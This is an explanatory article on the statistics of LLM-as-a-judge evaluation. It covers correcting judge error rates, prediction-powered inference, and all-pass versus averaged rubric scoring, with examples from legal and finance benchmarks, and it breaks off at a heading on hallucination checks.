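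The same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel out when a model's true score is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The raw score is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it. The point is 18% for the fire-safety judge, which would therefore underrate almost any useful model. The judge in the Polish medical exams had about the same sensitivity but a specificity of only about 84%, so its point is roughly 51%. It overrated the four models in that study, whose true average was 30%, but it would have underrated a model that got 80% right.

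### How a lenient judge hides differences

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the term (1 − specificity) drops out of the difference between their scores:

*apparent gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, J is 0.21, so a true gap of 20 points appears as about 4:

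| True score | Score from the lenient judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 93.9% |

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found error rates close to these. They had 14 language models write feedback comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the comments as valid or invalid. People graded the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no vote could have caught them. But only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with these error rates would still be right about 91% of the time.

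The study's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the best newer ones do much better, at least on some material. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy of 94.7% on RuVerBench's research reports gives a J of 0.89, so a true 20-point gap would appear as about 18 points. Qwen3.5-9B's 71.6% on coding transcripts gives a J of 0.43, which would shrink the same gap to about 9 points.

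Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first treated a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. The largest error in any of the six models' scores was then 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. The second was a regression that applies the first equation above to every pair of model and judge and solves for all the true scores and error rates together. When it was given the human grades for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

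This is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the six models had true scores between 92.8% and 95.4%. Without a judge, guessing each model's score as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

### Why the corrected score needs a wider interval

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited sample. Suppose specialists graded 100 of a model's answers, found 72 correct and 28 wrong, and measured the same error rates for the judge as in the fire-safety study. The judge then graded 1,000 more answers by that model and passed 62.1%. A 95% interval that reflects only the 1,000 verdicts is narrow, from 59.1% to 65.1%, and excludes the specialists' 72%.

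The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also includes the uncertainty of the expert-graded sample. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the standard error is √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where:

- A = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of answers graded only by the judge
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of wrong answers in the expert sample
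- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of correct answers in the expert sample

In the example, the 95% interval is 72.0% ± 8.4 points. About three-quarters of the sum A + B + C comes from C, the uncertainty about sensitivity, so even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would only narrow the interval to ± 7.6 points.

The 100 expert grades alone would have given 72.0% ± 8.8, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats expert grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the best case of a true score of 50% and unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another general benchmark.

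### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gets more out of the same grades. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error in the expert-graded sample:

*estimate = judge's rate on the other answers − (judge's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)*

Suppose the judge passes 65% of the answers outside the sample. In the sample, it passed 62.1% and the experts passed 72.0%, so its average error was −9.9 points. PPI subtracts this error from 65% to get an estimate of 74.9%. The estimate is higher than the experts' 72.0% because the judge passed slightly more of the other answers than of the sample, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than the rest.

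A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the 2.9-point difference by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding it to the experts' rate. The weight is smaller when the judge is less reliable. In this example it would be about 0.64, for an estimate of about 74%. If the judge were useless, the weight would be zero and the estimate would be the experts' rate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three. Their formulas give these results for the earlier example, with 100 expert grades and 1,000 further verdicts, of which 62.1% were passes:

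| Method | Estimate and 95% interval | Expert grades needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62.1% ± 3.0 | (biased) |
| Expert grades alone | 72.0% ± 8.8 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72.0% ± 8.4 | 109 |
| PPI | 72.0% ± 7.1 | 154 |
| PPI++ | 72.0% ± 6.1 | 209 |

With PPI++, the judge is worth about 109 extra expert grades, which is a real saving when specialists charge by the hour.

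Weak judges reduce the need for human grading much less. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes for each pair of models (41 to 49 votes) as the human-graded sample. Their judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula, so adding the judges did not make the estimates more precise.

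Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The fire-safety judge reaches about 0.57. A judge with the Singapore study's error rates would reach only about 0.06 on that study's data, despite being right 91% of the time. Arawjo's software also does not report any statistics when there are fewer than 15 human grades.

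PPI needs only the difference between two scores, so it also works for weighted rubrics, where each task is scored from 0 to 1. Its main drawback is that specialists have to grade a sample of answers from every tested model, which means 2,000 answers for 20 models with 100 answers each.

### When correction fails

With Rogan-Gladen, a builder can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, instead of measuring them again for each one, but only if the rates are the same for every model. They differ when a judge favours its own answers, because it wrongly passes more of those answers and so has a lower specificity for them.

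Correcting a score for the judge's errors can give a worse result than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Measured against the known answers, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen.

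| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made Qwen look far better when it was actually worse. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. In mathematics, the judge's J was not clearly different for the two models, but correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and making a weaker claim when it is low or differs between models.

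High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Crayton (*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the wording of the prompt. For one pair of prompts, it found a difference of 9.3 points, while the reference grader found 2.3. The reference grader was a language model, so this shows that the two graders disagree, but not which one is right.

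Correction also fails when the expert-graded sample doesn't represent the answers being scored. Builders can cause this by sampling equal numbers of the judge's passes and fails and forgetting to reweight the results. In the fire-safety study, such a sample would put sensitivity at about 78% instead of 85%, and the "corrected" score would be almost 80% instead of 72%. A sample of especially hard cases has a similar effect. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on a sample with extra hard cases.

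Even careful studies sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one set of items also apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The study measured the model's sensitivity as 0.871 and its specificity as 0.968 on 164 pairs, then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The 164 pairs included none in which both comments came from human reviewers, so the study did not test whether the same rates apply to such pairs.

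The Rogan-Gladen formula becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity sum to nearly 1, because it divides by J, which is their sum minus 1. With a J of 0.21, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. For a judge with a specificity of 0.25, any observed rate below 75% gives a negative corrected rate.

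### All-pass scores

An all-pass score counts whole tasks, so correcting it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on whole tasks. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, also says that error rates should be measured at the same level as the reported score.

Suppose each task has ten criteria, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% on each one. Suppose also that 40% of answers actually meet every criterion and the rest miss exactly one. If the judge's errors are independent, they compound across criteria, and it passes only 60% of the fully correct answers and 6% of the others. Its all-pass score is therefore 28%. Correcting this score with the criterion-level rates lowers it to 21%, further from the true 40%. With the whole-task rates, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%, the formula gives the correct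 40%.

The builder can't safely calculate the whole-task rates from the criterion-level ones. A judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong, so its errors are not independent. Whole-task specificity also depends on how many criteria the failing answers miss. In the example, the judge wrongly passes 6% of answers that miss one criterion but less than 1% of those that miss two, so its specificity would be lower for a model whose failing answers mostly miss one criterion than for a model whose failing answers mostly miss more.

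Specialists therefore have to grade every criterion on each sampled task, and each task counts as a single observation. If only 10% of answers truly pass, 100 fully graded tasks will contain about ten passing answers from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. PPI++ is a better choice in this case because it relies mainly on the specialists' all-pass rate when the judge's grades add little information.

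## Averaging criteria or requiring all of them

Once the judge has marked every criterion, the builder needs a rule to combine the verdicts into one grade for the answer. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of judge. With the same verdicts, the tenant's answer can score anywhere from 0% to 83%, depending on the rule.

### One answer under seven rules

The answer met four of its five criteria and missed the exception that lets the landlord keep repair costs.

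| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Weighted average (exception 6, others 1) | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Weighted average with penalties | 3 / 9 | 33% |
| Critical criterion (the exception) | missed, so no credit | 0% |
| Threshold of 80% on the plain average | 80% reaches 80% | Pass |
| Near-pass (at most one miss) | 1 miss | Pass |
| All-pass | 1 miss | Fail |

The penalty row replaces "Makes no false statement about the law" with the list of negative criteria from earlier, so the positive weights add up to 9 instead of 10. The answer makes none of the listed errors, so it loses no points. If it had also told the tenant that the landlord could keep money for unpaid rent, the 4-point penalty would have brought the total to −1, which the program raises to 0. Penalties can also cover irrelevant material. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of an answer that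 discusses a section of the US tax code unrelated to the question.

When some criteria are critical, an answer's score can depend heavily on which ones get that label. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, gives zero to any answer that misses a mandatory criterion. Other answers start at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.35 for "good-to-have" criteria and 0.25 for "ideal" ones. The tenant's answer scores 0 if the exception is mandatory. But the lawyers could make only the deadline and the absence of false statements mandatory, and treat the exception and the next step as good to have and the citation as ideal. The same answer would then score 0.40 + 0.35 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.825.

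Pass rates are just as sensitive to the choice of thresholds. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A judge scored each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a task passed if the weighted average reached 85% and no part scored below 3. The researchers then recalculated the pass rates under other thresholds for 19 combinations of model and agent software.

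| Threshold | All 19 combinations | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

Opus completes most everyday tasks or hardly any, depending on the threshold. The ranking of the 19 combinations barely changed between thresholds of 75% and 90%, so a threshold is much safer for comparing models than for describing what a single model can do. The minimum score for each part made almost no difference, since removing it would have let only 5 more of the 1,463 runs pass.

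### The arithmetic of all-pass

Suppose an answer meets each of *k* criteria with probability *p*, and that meeting one has no bearing on meeting another. The chance that it meets all of them is:

*all-pass rate = pᵏ*

| Criterion pass rate | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 82% | 66% | 44% | 9% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 30% |
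| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

Sixty criteria is a realistic number. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria in total, or about 60 per task. In its main example, an agent searches the files of a planned acquisition for contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

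In practice, misses are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others and one mistake can cause an agent to miss several criteria. Each issue in the acquisition task has four to nine criteria, covering, for example, the facts, the severity rating and the recommended action, so an agent that overlooks an issue will probably miss most of its criteria.

This clustering raises the all-pass rate. Suppose a model meets 99.5% of criteria on half the tasks and 92.5% on the other half. Its average is still 96%. With 60 criteria per task, it passes 0.995⁶⁰ = 74% of the easier tasks and 0.925⁶⁰ = 1% of the harder ones, so its all-pass rate is about 37% instead of 9%. The top model on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a leaderboard for the held-out part of Harvey's benchmark, fell between these two rates, meeting 96.3% of criteria and passing 27.1% of tasks.

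Two models with the same criterion pass rate can therefore differ fourfold in all-pass rate. This matters because a model that is nearly flawless on half its tasks is more useful than one that makes two or three mistakes on almost every task, if the user can tell which half a task falls in.

The effect is also visible with shorter rubrics. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law, with an average of 9.4 criteria each. The benchmark tested 13 models that could search the web and case law. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the weighted points and met every criterion on 42.9% of the questions. If it had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would be expected to meet all 9.4 only about 23% of the time (0.854⁹·⁴). The actual rate is probably higher largely because missed criteria cluster in the same questions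 and because rubrics range from 1 to 31 criteria. Short rubrics raise the overall rate by more than long ones lower it. Newer models do better. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest all-pass rate on Vals AI's leaderboard for the benchmark in early November 2026, at 55.8%.

### Judge errors compound too

A few random judge errors barely change an average, but if an answer must pass every criterion, a single false fail makes a flawless answer fail. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A flawless answer graded on 60 criteria then passes only 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, it passes 94% of the time. A perfect model would therefore score about 55% with the first judge, and the leaderboard would not show that this was the maximum.

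False passes raise the score, and they matter most when failing answers have just one flaw. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawless and the other 900 each miss exactly one of 60 criteria. The judge marks an unmet criterion as met 10% of the time.

| False-fail rate | Flawless answers that pass | Flawed answers that pass | Reported all-pass rate | True all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | 85 | 17.9% | 10% |
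| 1% | 55 | 50 | 10.4% | 10% |

The less accurate judge gives the more accurate overall score, even though nearly half the answers it passes are flawed and it fails 45 of the 100 flawless ones. An answer with two flaws passes only if the judge misses both, so an answer with one flaw is more likely to pass by mistake. All-pass scores are therefore most prone to false passes when they measure strong models, whose failures are mostly near misses.

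Drozdov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, against the majority verdict of three attorneys on 341 criteria from 45 answers. They report that false positives were 5.6% of all criteria and false negatives were 7.0%. The attorneys marked 67.7% of criteria as met, so the judge failed 10% of the met criteria (7.0 / 67.7) and passed 17% of the unmet ones (5.6 / 32.3). If those errors were independent, a flawless answer with nine criteria would pass less than 40% of the time. Yet the judge and the attorneys agreed on whether an answer met every criterion for 39 of the 45 answers. The judge's errors were probably concentrated in the same answers, often ones that failed anyway, though 45 answers is a small sample.

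They chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Both models agreed with the attorneys 87.4% of the time, but Gemini's errors were mostly false fails, which would have lowered all-pass scores further. The choice was sensible. Their claim that the judge beats the human baseline is doubtful, because the 83.4% baseline appears to be how often two attorneys agreed. With three graders and yes/no verdicts, this implies that the average attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, more often than the judge's 87.4%, though the attorney's own vote helped form that majority.

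A near-pass rule gives some protection against false fails. With a 1% false-fail rate per criterion, a flawless answer graded on 60 criteria passes 88% of the time if the rule allows one miss, and 98% if it allows two. But the rule also excuses real misses. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, independently of the others, passes 9% of tasks under all-pass, 30% with one miss allowed and 57% with two. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, limits this problem by requiring correct final results. It allows a few breaches of modelling conventions, with a separate limit for each level of importance, partly to allow for judge errors.

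Running the judge several times can help or hurt, depending on how the benchmark combines the verdicts. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of 97 scientific tasks, has the judge assess each criterion three times and passes a task if the average score is at least 99.9 out of 100. If one of the three verdicts wrongly fails a criterion worth 5 points, the average falls to 98.3 and the task fails. A flawless answer with 20 such criteria therefore needs 60 correct verdicts. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being a false fail, the answer has a 55% chance of passing. Taking the majority verdict on each criterion first would raise that chance to over 99% if the errors were independent. Errors in repeated verdicts from one judge usually aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

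Verdicts that the program can't read also matter more under a strict rule. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether responses contained required elements and was wrong on 4.72% of the elements. With a pass mark of five elements, it gave the right overall result for 92.8% of the responses that could be scored. When unreadable verdicts counted as rejections, accuracy over all 210 responses was 85.2%. The test was unusually easy because the elements were sentences repeated word for word.

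### Effects on rubrics and rankings

In Legal Research Bench, the all-pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six criteria or fewer to 15.2% on those with thirteen or more. Harder questions may need longer rubrics, so length may not explain the whole drop. But two benchmarks with different rubric lengths can't be compared on all-pass, even if they cover the same field.

A rubric becomes stricter when it adds requirements, not just lines. If the housing lawyers split the exception into one criterion for the itemised list and another for the 30-day limit, the all-pass rate under a perfect judge stays the same, because an answer already needed both. With a real judge, the split adds one more chance of a false fail.

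All-pass grading also makes the criteria's weights irrelevant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes two symptoms of badly set weights: an answer scores high despite failing a core requirement, or loses too much for failing a secondary one. All-pass grading prevents the first problem but makes the second as severe as possible, because failing any secondary requirement fails the whole task. In Harvey's benchmark, an answer can fail over a formatting choice as well as over a fact or conclusion.

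Legal Research Bench gives some idea of how often lesser criteria decide the outcome. About 41% of failed answers missed a criterion with the top weight, which the attorneys reserved for points such as the central legal conclusion. The other 59% failed on lower-weighted criteria or on a check of the cited sources, where one invalid link is enough to fail an answer. Drozdov and colleagues argue that many of the lower-weighted criteria are still substantive, since they require a particular statute or controlling case. That is plausible, but it doesn't make them as important as the central conclusion.

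Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can give credit to an answer that says nothing. A blank page would score 20% on the tenant's rubric because it makes no false statement about the law. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, has many criteria that only forbid an error, and one that only permits the answer to mention a fact. An evasive answer would earn points for all of these under averaging. It gets no credit under the benchmark's own rule, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, because each rubric also has at least one criterion that requires some content.

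Rankings can change as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score of the 13 models in Legal Research Bench but came third on all-pass, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from sixth to ninth. Some of this reshuffling is noise, since only two of the 12 pairs of neighbours in the all-pass ranking differed significantly. The change was larger in EverydayBench, where GPT-6 Sol, run in an agent program called Qwen Code, was 17th of 19 by average score but 8th by pass rate. This could happen if it completed many tasks well and got zero on others, for instance by delivering a file in the wrong format.

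All-pass scores can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a task has 60 independent criteria, raising the share met from 80% to 90% leaves the all-pass rate below 1%, while raising it from 96% to 99% increases the all-pass rate from 9% to 55%. A reader who sees only the all-pass rate might think that models had suddenly learned to do legal work.

### Is an answer with one omission useless?

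The argument for all-pass comes from how people use professional work. Grupen and colleagues write that a report on eight of ten risks in an acquisition "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing. Vals AI adds that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it may seem sound. Everything in the tenant's answer is right, for example, but she can't tell from it that her landlord may be entitled to some of the money. *KWBench* makes the same point about financial models, which do harm if they use the wrong discount rate, however well their author explains them.

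These examples all involve vital omissions, so they support requiring only the critical criteria at least as well as requiring all of them. They justify an all-pass rule only if every criterion in the rubric is vital. Legal Research Bench comes close to meeting that condition. Its attorneys included only criteria they considered individually necessary, and together sufficient, for a correct answer, so an answer counts as correct there only if it passes all of them. PRBench's rubrics are meant to cover every aspect of a perfect response, so an all-pass rule would require perfection, which few clients need. Requiring only the criteria with the highest weights, which mark the indispensable parts of an answer, would make more sense.

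The value of an incomplete answer also depends on who reads it. A housing lawyer would notice the missing exception and add it in a minute, so the draft would still have saved time, but the tenant would send the letter without it. Harvey's tasks are closer to the lawyer's situation, because the instructions are written as if from a partner to an associate and the output is a draft for review. Harvey also wants its benchmark to show where agents can do all, some or none of a task, but under all-pass scoring an agent that does some of a task gets the same score as one that does none. However, a reviewer has to find the omission before fixing it. If that means rereading every contract in the file, the draft has saved much less time than a reader would expect from its 96% score.

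The legal news site LawNext points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its benchmark reflects the company's choices about good legal work. Those choices matter more under all-pass grading than under averaging, because an otherwise good answer can fail on any one of them.

Professionals might also fail under all-pass scoring. An associate with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria in the acquisition task would pass only 32% of the time. Whether real associates do better is unknown, and neither Drozdov and colleagues nor Harvey's announcement reports a human baseline under all-pass scoring. Vals AI tested lawyers in a legal research study in October 2025, but scored them by weighted average, giving the lawyers 69% and the AI products 74% to 78%. An average of 69% is compatible with almost any all-pass rate up to 69%, so the study doesn't show how often lawyers would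 meet every criterion.

*MBABench-2.0* deliberately omits a human baseline. It argues that the work itself sets the standard, and that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague checked their work. A reliable figure would also need several qualified people per task. These difficulties are real, but a benchmark builder could choose and describe one realistic setting, such as associates with three years' experience working for four hours without review. Without a human baseline, a 43% all-pass rate can show that a model often falls short of the attorneys' standard, but not that it does worse than attorneys would on the same tasks.

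Even expert graders can disagree about whether an answer meets every criterion. In Legal Research Bench, attorneys gave the same all-pass verdict for 87.9% of answers, so the verdict on about one answer in eight depended on which attorney graded it.

### A mixed rule: Finance Agent v2

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* combines critical criteria with partial credit. It has 927 questions of the kind an entry-level financial analyst would answer from company filings. Each question has weighted checks, some of which experts have marked as dealbreakers, meaning facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must include. An answer that fails any dealbreaker gets zero, and any other answer gets the weighted average of its checks. Vals AI ranks models by this partial-credit score and also reports an all-pass score.

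At the end of October 2026, the best partial-credit score was 65.4% and the best all-pass score was 55.8%. This gap of about 10 points is far smaller than the 42-point gap between Opus 4.8's two scores in Legal Research Bench. This is probably because the dealbreakers have already reduced the worst answers to zero, so fluent but wrong answers earn fewer points. The model with the best partial-credit score must have passed all the dealbreakers on at least 65.4% of questions, since an answer that fails one scores zero and no answer can earn more than full credit.

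This rule seems the best for most professional benchmarks. In the tenant's rubric, the lawyers could make the exception and the deadline dealbreakers and leave the citation as an ordinary check. An answer that omitted the exception would get nothing, because that omission could lose the claim. If the answer omitted only the section number, it would keep most of its credit, since the reader would just have to look up the reference.

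The rule still depends on judgment calls that readers can't see in the score. One is which criteria count as dealbreakers. Under the *KWBench* formula, that choice can move the same answer from 0 to 0.825. Another is how far a number can be from the expected one and still pass. On one question, a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, valued a company and came close to the expected figures, but its figures fell outside the tolerance and it failed most of the checks. Vals AI had tightened the tolerances since the previous version, so some answers that used to pass now fail.

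A judge error on a dealbreaker also does as much damage as any error under an all-pass rule. But a question with three dealbreakers gives the judge only three chances to wrongly remove a good answer's credit, compared with 60 under an all-pass rule with 60 criteria. With a false-fail rate of 1%, 97% of flawless answers would keep their credit. The builder can also focus the specialists' time on the dealbreakers, because a second opinion on three verdicts per answer is affordable and one on 60 usually isn't.

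Whatever rule the builder chooses for the headline score, they can easily also publish how many answers missed zero, one, two, or more criteria, with missed critical criteria counted separately. Readers could then decide for themselves whether an answer with one small omission is a success. It might be for a law firm whose partners check every draft, but not for a tenants' advice service with no lawyer on hand.

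## The Legal Agent Benchmark under different graders

Three organisations have graded AI agents on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark since its release in May 2026. All three require an answer to meet every criterion, but they use different judges, agent software and versions of the data, and their leaderboards rank the models in different orders.

### What the agents have to do

The 1,250 public tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice. Harvey wrote them by splitting matters that practising lawyers had handled into the jobs that associates usually do. The instructions average fifty words. Each task comes with a folder of documents, and the agent has to work out which ones are relevant.

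In the acquisition example, a fictional buyer wants to pay $458 million for Crestview Software Solutions. The agent has to find change-of-control clauses, which might, for example, let a supplier end its contract. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a pay plan. The agent has to write a memo that goes through the contracts one by one, rates each risk and recommends what to do about it.

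Some of the 57 criteria only require the memo to state a fact, such as that one licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others depend on several documents. Grupen and colleagues explain that the memo also has to add up the total financial exposure and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

Harvey keeps another 120 tasks private, five from each practice area, and the leaderboards use these. Scores on the public tasks should be compared separately from leaderboard scores. This applies to Fireworks AI's *Open Source Agents, Frontier Advisors*, which describes a test on 100 public tasks.

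### Four ways of grading

Harvey itself published the first scores in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 5.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 4.2%, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Harvey graded each run several times with judges from different model families and averaged the results.

Two outside organisations then built leaderboards. Vals AI runs agents in Harvey's own software, with some fixes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a more independent version, with different agent software and shorter prompts for both the agent and the judge. Its replacement, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also checks for hallucinations, defined as statements that the task's source documents contradict or don't support.

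| | Harvey | Artificial Analysis v1.0 | Vals AI v1.1 | Artificial Analysis v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Judges | Several model families | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Agent software | Harvey's | Stirrup | Harvey's, with fixes | Stirrup (no change announced) |
| Rule | All-pass, averaged over gradings | All-pass | All-pass, averaged over judges | All-pass, averaged over judges; zero for a material hallucination |
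| Best model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Astra for Law 6.2 |
| Best score | 7.1% | 14.2% | 27.08% | 20.8% |

Vals AI's leaderboard averages the two judges' verdicts on whole tasks, so if GPT-5.5 marks every criterion as met but Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks one as unmet, the task counts as half a pass. With 120 tasks and two judges, each model gets 240 verdicts. Gemini 4 Argon's 27.08% is 65 passes, and Muse Ember, in second place, has 60. That gap could easily be due to chance in a set of 120 tasks.

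Harvey's five scores from May are also multiples of 1/240, after rounding, so they probably come from 120 tasks and two judges as well. If so, GPT-5.5's 2.1% represents only five passing verdicts. Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three equal groups, found that a different model led each, and concluded that no single model is best for all legal work. GPT-5.5 led one group with at most five passes out of 80 verdicts. The conclusion may be right, but these results are very weak evidence for it.

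The same model can score very differently when the grader and software change. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 26.7% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's first version, according to Moonshot's own Kimi site, but only 12.92% on Vals AI's leaderboard. The lower score is surprising because Vals AI's set-up looks easier. It gives agents Harvey's instructions and scripts for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, while Artificial Analysis left these out and accepted a file only if its name was exactly right.

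The judge may account for some of the difference. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was well calibrated when tested against a panel of leading models, but a judge that is right on average can still be too lenient with one model. However, when Drozdov and colleagues tested the same judge against attorneys, most of its errors were false fails, which would have lowered K3's score. Only regrading the same K3 answers with both sets of judges would separate the judge's effect from the software's.

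### 96% of criteria but 27% of tasks

Gemini 4 Argon's 27.08% came with a criterion pass rate of 96.3%. If the private tasks average 60 criteria, as the public ones do, independent misses would have given it an all-pass rate of only about 10%. Other leading models on Vals AI's leaderboard also did much better than independence predicts:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Prediction if misses are independent |
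|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Muse Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 9% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

The misses therefore seem to cluster, as they did in Legal Research Bench, though differences in rubric length may again explain part of the gap.

The results by practice area also suggest that some tasks are much easier than others. On average, the 44 models on the leaderboard passed about 12% of all tasks but 30.5% of those on energy and natural resources. Yet intellectual property and corporate acquisitions had the highest criterion pass rates. Each area has only five tasks, so one or two easy ones could have produced the energy result, which makes it weak evidence of which areas of law suit AI.

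The two scores also give a rough estimate of how many criteria a model misses when it fails a task. Gemini 4 Argon missed 3.7% of criteria overall, all in the 73% of tasks it failed, so it missed about 5% of the criteria in an average failed task, or three out of 60. Those three could be formatting choices or everything the rubric required about one dangerous contract, and the scores don't show which. Artificial Analysis also publishes near-pass rates, which allow one or two misses, but these don't show it either.

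Argon misses only about three criteria in an average failed task. Two judges who disagreed on 5% of criteria would differ on about that many in a task with 60, so many tasks could pass with one judge and fail with the other.

Disagreement also affects the criterion pass rate. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, but now averages their two pass rates. If each judge passed 96% of criteria and they disagreed on 5%, the old method would give 93.5% and the new one 96%. A reader who compared an old score with a new one could mistake the difference in method for progress.

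### The hallucination check

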